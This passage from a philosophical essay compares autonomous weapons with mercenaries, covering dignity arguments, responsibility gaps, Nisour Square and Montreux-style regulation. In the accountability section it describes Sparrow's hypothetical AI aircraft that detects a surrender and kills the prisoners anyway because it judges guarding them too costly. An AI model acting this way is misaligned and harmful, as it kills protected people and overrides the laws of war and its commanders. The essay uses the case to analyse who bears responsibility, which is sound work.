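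In a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They argue that if a state may send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is consistent with respect. Sparrow answered that they had considered only the civilians the weapons spare, not the people the weapons target. He is right that sparing a bystander does not show respect for the soldier who dies. But Skerker and colleagues point out that the methods people usually call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, while autonomous weapons need not.

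The philosopher Richard Dean accepts that conventions of respect give us some reason to follow them, even when they rest on superstition. Suppose an enemy believes copper contaminates the soul and asks us not to use bullets that contain it. If other bullets work just as well, we have some reason to agree. But if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, those benefits outweigh that reason. Dean thinks revulsion at autonomous weapons is a similarly weak reason not to use them, which saving lives could easily outweigh.

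He also doubts that the revulsion is as widespread as Sparrow says. In the 2013 survey on which Sparrow mainly relies, 39% of respondents strongly opposed autonomous weapons and 16% somewhat opposed them, but nobody asked them why. In a 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch, about 61% were opposed. When asked why, two thirds of these opponents, or roughly 40% of all respondents, said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Some of them may have been stating a moral view without feeling disgust.

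Sparrow's argument from revulsion would also count against hiring mercenaries if the widespread condemnation of them reflected a convention that killing for hire expresses contempt. Baker would presumably ask, as he did in answering the Human Rights Council, what is actually wrong with mercenaries. Haiden (2025) asks much the same about autonomous weapons in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*. He thinks the weapons disturb us because a thing without consciousness kills a conscious being, but that the usual arguments fail to show that this always violates dignity. In his view, we first have to settle how to express respect for conscious life.

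Baker's own objection to arguments from dignity, in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), is more practical. He expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous operation and remote control. When such a drone kills someone, outsiders will not know which mode it was in, so they will only be able to say that the person's dignity might have been violated. Baker concedes that a secret violation is still a violation, like that of a peeping Tom who never gets caught. But he thinks such violations are a strange basis for regulating war, where the rules are almost entirely about physical harm.

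The ban on mutilating the dead shows that the laws of war are not entirely about preventing suffering. Anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons, whether to protect dignity or for another reason, has to find out whether a drone was switched to autonomous mode. Mercenaries' motives are also hard to observe.

### Whom do soldiers permit to attack them?

Baker also complained in 2018 that critics had asserted a violation of dignity without convincingly explaining how it comes about. Skerker and colleagues offer an explanation, which begins with why soldiers may kill each other. They argue that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, because those institutions protect other people's rights, which is why a tourist has to obey the local police. Soldiers who enlist therefore give up their claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and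 gain permission to attack them in return. This exchange comes with the role, whether or not soldiers state it.

They can give up that claim only to someone capable of having duties, who understands what a life is worth and can judge when to hold back. Skerker and colleagues think that a machine cannot understand this, because it has no life of its own to value and no death to fear. Nor can a commander pass his permission on to the machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to see a client's financial papers may not send them to another firm. An autonomous weapon that kills a soldier therefore violates his rights, even if a human being could permissibly have shot him at the same moment.

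On this account, greed alone would not disqualify a fighter, because he needs only the ability to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it. A mercenary who fights for money has that ability. Even a lucrepath may have it, if he can see that something is wrong and does it anyway because it pays.

A mercenary's legal position might mean that he wrongs the soldiers he kills. Skerker and colleagues say that irregular fighters without combatant status do so, and a mercenary as Article 47 defines him has no right to that status. On a strict reading, he wrongs every soldier he kills, as the robot does, even though he is human. But a government could remedy this by enlisting him, or by agreeing with other governments to change the law. Fabre argues that he should have the same rights and liabilities as a soldier, and Coady told an Atlantic Council podcast that mercenaries should be treated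 as combatants. No treaty could give a machine an understanding of death. If Skerker and colleagues are right that a machine wrongs the soldiers it kills because it lacks this understanding, the parity argument fails here, because the mercenary does not share that fault.

The comparison with dogs has the opposite problem. Skerker and colleagues come close to making the objection that Baker could not find when they say that an army of trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it attacked. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to doubt their theory. Skerker and colleagues might reply that the handler chooses the targets, but a combat assault dog often decides whom to bite.

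Skerker and colleagues also direct their objection only at future machines that could follow the rules of war at least as well as people do. They grant that an unsophisticated weapon is only a means by which a soldier kills, so the objection may not apply to many of the fairly simple weapons Baker has in mind. Oddly, it would not apply to a crude weapon that attacks any radar signal, but a weapon that followed the rules of war far more reliably would violate the rights of everyone it killed. They explain that a machine could avoid mistaking a camera for a gun, or reacting a moment too late, without being a moral agent or understanding why killing matters. They do not say how sophisticated a weapon has to be before its user has handed over the targeting and the objection applies.

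## Accountability and control

A mercenary who massacres prisoners can stand trial for it. Sparrow's earlier case against autonomous weapons, *Killer Robots* (2007), rests on the claim that nobody could fairly stand trial if a sufficiently autonomous weapon did the same. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which someone has died wrongfully and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

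Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The targeting system works and the orders are clear. The machine detects the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, whoever deploys it takes on that risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

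Armed forces usually say that the commander is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment knows that some shells may land off target and accepts that risk. Sparrow agrees for existing weapons, but argues that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions but don't determine them, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commander for the result.

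The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine punishing them, and that punishment has to involve suffering. We could lock a robot up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot's suffering moved us as a person's does, so that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of using it in place of soldiers.

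Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for killing in war. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he says, we treat them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The rules of war also have to apply to someone, and war crimes trials require defendants. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidental deaths in war, but he objects to weapons that make this the normal case.

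In the article, Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers and never mentions mercenaries. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so the adults who send them to fight do not fully control them, but the children do not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects sophisticated weapons to stay in the same position for the foreseeable future. An adult mercenary differs because he understands what killing is and a court can punish him.

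### Nisour Square

Mercenaries nevertheless have a reputation for escaping punishment. On 16 September 2007, Blackwater guards working for the US State Department opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad, killing 17 civilians by the Iraqi government's count. Dickinson mentions the shooting as one of several incidents that gave the company its poor reputation.

For years it was unclear who could try the guards. The American-led occupation authority had given contractors immunity from Iraqi courts. A US statute covered crimes abroad by contractors who supported the Defense Department's mission, but the guards' lawyers argued that it did not apply to guards working for the State Department. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed the charges because prosecutors had used statements the guards had been forced to give investigators. An appeals court revived the case, and in 2014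 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three other guards of manslaughter. In 2017 the appeals court confirmed that the statute applied, but it ordered a new trial for Slatten because the jury had not heard a co-defendant's statement that he himself had fired first. Another jury convicted Slatten of murder in 2018. President Donald Trump pardoned all four men in December 2020.

In a note to his 2007 article, Sparrow distinguishes between being unable in practice to punish the person responsible for a crime, which happens often, and a case in which it would make no sense to punish anyone. Nisour Square was a failure of the first kind. The lawyers argued about which court had jurisdiction, which evidence the jury could hear and who shot first, but they all assumed that somebody had fired and could be guilty. People who think the pardons were wrong also know whom to blame for them.

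Victims' families may find it as bad for a guilty person to go free as for nobody to be guilty, but the difference matters for reform. A legislature can extend a statute to cover State Department guards, and a government can refuse contractors immunity. If Sparrow is right about autonomous weapons, no change in jurisdiction would help, because there would be nobody for the court to try. Baker therefore cannot answer him by pointing out that we put up with contractors who are hard to prosecute.

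Some writers think the responsibility gap for weapons would also be a failure of institutions. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department study centre in Hawaii, blames any gap on "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". It warns that leaders may use confidence scores and approval procedures as a "moral car wash", so that violence feels authorised by the system and not like their own act. The opposite view, that nobody is clearly responsible once humans lose meaningful control, is still common. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) attributes it to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, among others.

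### When a state uses both

Dickinson compares contractors and autonomous weapons directly. Her first concern is how easily a president can go to war. In 2011 Barack Obama joined the air campaign in Libya without the approval of Congress. Government lawyers argued that a military operation is a war in the constitutional sense only if it is long and substantial, which typically means exposing American troops to significant risk. Some added that the campaign did not count as "hostilities", which by law must stop after sixty days unless Congress approves them. Drones carried out 145 strikes on Libya, almost half of the American total. Dickinson thinks that drones and contractors made such arguments possible by keeping troops out of danger, and that official casualty figures look low partly because they include neither drones nor contractors.

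Leaving dead contractors out of the casualty figures is worse than leaving out lost drones, because it omits people who died, such as the two CIA contractors whom militants killed in Benghazi in 2012. Using contractors can hide deaths from voters, whereas using drones reduces deaths on the side that flies them. Both may still make leaders more willing to fight. The drones over Libya had remote pilots, so the example shows the effect of reducing the risk to troops, which does not depend on whether the weapons choose their own targets.

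Her other concern is the prosecution of war crimes. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and had effective control over the subordinate. The doctrine is hard to apply when a contractor commits a war crime, because the officials who manage the contract may have too little control over him. With autonomous weapons, a commander may have enough control, but the doctrine also requires a subordinate's crime, and a weapon can't commit one because it has no criminal intent.

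Dickinson gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radar and dives onto it. If one killed many civilians, the suspects could include the person who could have overridden it, the local commander, the officials who set the policy, the people who wrote the targeting criteria, the engineers and anyone who supplied intelligence. Using contractors makes the list longer and puts some of the suspects outside the government. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Dickinson discusses, notes that most war crimes require intent or recklessness. If nobody on the list had either, Crootof would look to civil liability, which means compensation rather than prison.

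In Dickinson's example there are too many suspects, whereas Sparrow thinks that for some decisions there is no suitable person to hold responsible. A government can shorten a list of suspects by deciding in advance who must approve what. Dickinson wrote in 2018 that no fully autonomous weapons were in operation, but Palladium's *War by Other Means* has since reported that both sides in Ukraine have fielded fully autonomous drones, and that these have killed soldiers.

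### How often may a weapon be wrong?

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's argument, starting with his comparison with child soldiers. They agree that there are killings for which nobody is fully responsible, such as that of the toddler James Bulger, whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in England in 1993, if we suppose that their parents could not have foreseen it. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out, as Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, did with the children he abducted in and around Uganda. Kony is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller think the same holds for anyone who gives a dangerous task to an agent who is not competent to do it, whether a child, a learner driver or a robot.

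That deals with reckless deployment. For careful deployment, they borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system ought to be given its building cost, its usefulness and who suffers if it fails. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because a driver took a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge marked for five, the driver is to blame. But if the builders met the right standard and the bridge fell in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building for such a flood would have wasted money that people needed elsewhere.

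If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, we have to look at many patients to know whether it meets the standard, because a single case shows very little. A company whose drug meets the standard may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, but it has done nothing blameworthy. Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons would create a "blameworthiness gap" of this kind. A weapon might, for example, be permitted to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. Regulators would be to blame if they set no standard, engineers if the weapon didn't meet the standard, and commanders if they used the weapon outside its limits. But if they all did their jobs, some civilians would still die without anyone being to blame.

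Civilians never agreed to bear the risk from autonomous weapons, and the soldiers whom the weapons replace get the benefit. Simpson and Müller therefore ask when it is fair to change who bears a risk. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a one in 500,000 chance of death.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
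| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than reducing it equally, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die so that the rest are safer. Reducing the risk unequally makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble unequal reduction. The side that uses them removes the risk to its own soldiers, and civilians on the other side also benefit if the weapons endanger them less than human soldiers would.

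They conclude that the weapons must pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and as little risk as the technology allows. They advise governments to regulate the weapons rather than ban them.

This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody would be to blame for some deaths, since we already accept such deaths from bridges and medicines. It is less convincing for Sparrow's own example, in which a working machine decides to kill prisoners. Simpson and Müller would call it negligent to deploy such a machine. But if it had passed every test and killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, it is hard to see who was negligent, and we have to decide whether we can treat a deliberate massacre as nobody's fault, like a flood. Testing these weapons is also harder than testing drugs, because an enemy will look for ways to make them fail.

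The tolerance level does not apply to mercenaries. A government could not excuse a guard who murders a civilian by showing that its guards rarely murder civilians, because the guard is to blame however rare such murders are. So if Simpson and Müller are right, a death that is nobody's fault is easier to accept when a machine causes it, and their defence does not need the comparison with mercenaries.

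### The dog's owner

Baker's account of control and accountability also relies more on the dog analogy than on the mercenary analogy. Principles into Practice's *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training card for people who develop AI for the UK Ministry of Defence, summarises his argument. An owner must train and restrain a dog, and is accountable if it unexpectedly attacks someone. The authorities may put the dog down to protect the public, not to punish the dog. The card adds that someone looking after a neighbour's dog is accountable for what it does, but the neighbour shares the blame if they forgot to mention that it hates postmen. A manufacturer that hid a weapon's faults from an army would similarly share the blame.

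The example of the dog's owner shows that we can, to some extent, hold people accountable for agents that they do not fully control and that nobody can punish. We may expect a careful owner to pay the medical bills after an attack that nobody could have foreseen, but few people would send that owner to prison for assault. Sparrow's worry is about convicting officers of war crimes, so the example does little to address it.

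But Sparrow's argument does not apply to the weapons Baker mainly has in mind. Sparrow says that if an agent has little or no autonomy, the person who put it in place is responsible for the outcome. A drone that runs on ordinary algorithms and attacks anything shaped like a tank probably has that little autonomy, and a dog may too. Sparrow and Baker could agree that a commander is responsible for what such a drone does, and disagree only about much more sophisticated machines.

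### Regulating the employer

Baker has argued that the important questions about contractors are who employs them and for what. Governments took a similar approach in the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) organised and published in September 2008, a year after Nisour Square. The document collects duties that states already have, partly to correct the idea that private military companies work in a legal vacuum. The ICRC's *Montreux Document in a nutshell* explains that the document is not a treaty and creates no new obligations.

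According to *The Montreux Document*, a summary by the Swiss foreign ministry, these duties fall on the states that hire the companies, the states where they operate and the states where they are based. The document also recommends about 70 good practices, such as licensing companies and supervising them better. *Busting the Unaccountability Myth*, an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, mentions a system of surveillance and sanctions, as well as advice not to use contractors for work that clearly requires force.

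*Introducing Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Baker, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proposed Montreux as a model in case the UN talks reached stalemate. The states at Montreux had made progress by setting aside the question of whether anyone should use contractors. Experts who met in Canberra in 2019 set aside the same question about autonomous weapons and produced six principles. One makes humans responsible for using the weapons, and another applies the usual accountability of commanders. The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta responded by asking whether such principles address the central issue in the debate.

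Much of this model also works for autonomous weapons. A state can test a weapon before buying it, license its maker, limit where commanders may use it and keep records of each attack, much as it can vet and supervise a military company. Naming the responsible officer in advance also answers part of Sparrow's complaint about fairness, at least if the officer knows the weapon's limits and may refuse to launch it.

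The analogy raises two difficulties. First, a contractor who commits a crime has duties of his own in addition to his employer's, so a prosecutor who cannot reach the state can still prosecute him. An autonomous weapon has no duties, so accountability depends entirely on the state and the people who work for it. Second, the Montreux Document advises governments to keep contractors away from work that clearly requires force. Applied to autonomous weapons, that advice would rule out most of their intended uses, so someone who wants a ban could also cite the document.

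Voluntary rules may also be too weak. In 2010, two years after Montreux, Aegis Defence Services, then one of the world's largest private military companies, set up an office in Switzerland. This started a debate about whether such companies should need a licence, a Swiss official explains in the Swiss FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today than it has been for many years*. Switzerland, which had helped to create the document, later passed a law on private security services. The United States drafted a non-binding declaration on military AI in 2023, and support for it has grown from 32 states to 54, according to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. Like Montreux, the declaration may make binding laws easier to write later, but it cannot replace them.

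### More capable machines

In 2022 Baker left general AI out of his argument because he considered it a distant prospect. Four years later, AI agents can do long, skilled tasks, such as writing large computer programs, with little supervision. It is no longer safe to assume that weapons will keep using simple software.

Greater skill would not by itself make a weapon more like a mercenary. Sparrow writes that a machine could make complex battlefield decisions in a fraction of a second, with more expertise than any human being, and still not be a suitable object of punishment. On his account, as a weapon improves, it becomes less like an artillery shell, for which the commander is responsible, and more like a child soldier, for whose actions Sparrow thinks nobody is properly responsible. The comparison with a dog and its owner therefore also fits less well as weapons improve.

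Not everyone accepts that responsibility requires the capacity to suffer. Sparrow names the philosopher Daniel Dennett as the most serious defender of the view that machines could be morally responsible. If responsibility required only understanding reasons and responding to criticism, a capable AI might qualify much sooner. Even then, it is unclear what a trial would achieve if the army could delete the guilty program and install another copy.

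Sparrow imagines a robot that earns wages, spends them on its own projects and has its pay docked for minor offences. That robot would be close to a literal mercenary, and if it could also suffer and understand blame, it could answer for its crimes as a mercenary does. But a mercenary has chosen the work and can leave it, whereas a machine built to fight and unable to refuse would be more like a conscript. Its owners would have to justify their treatment of the machine as well as their treatment of the enemy.
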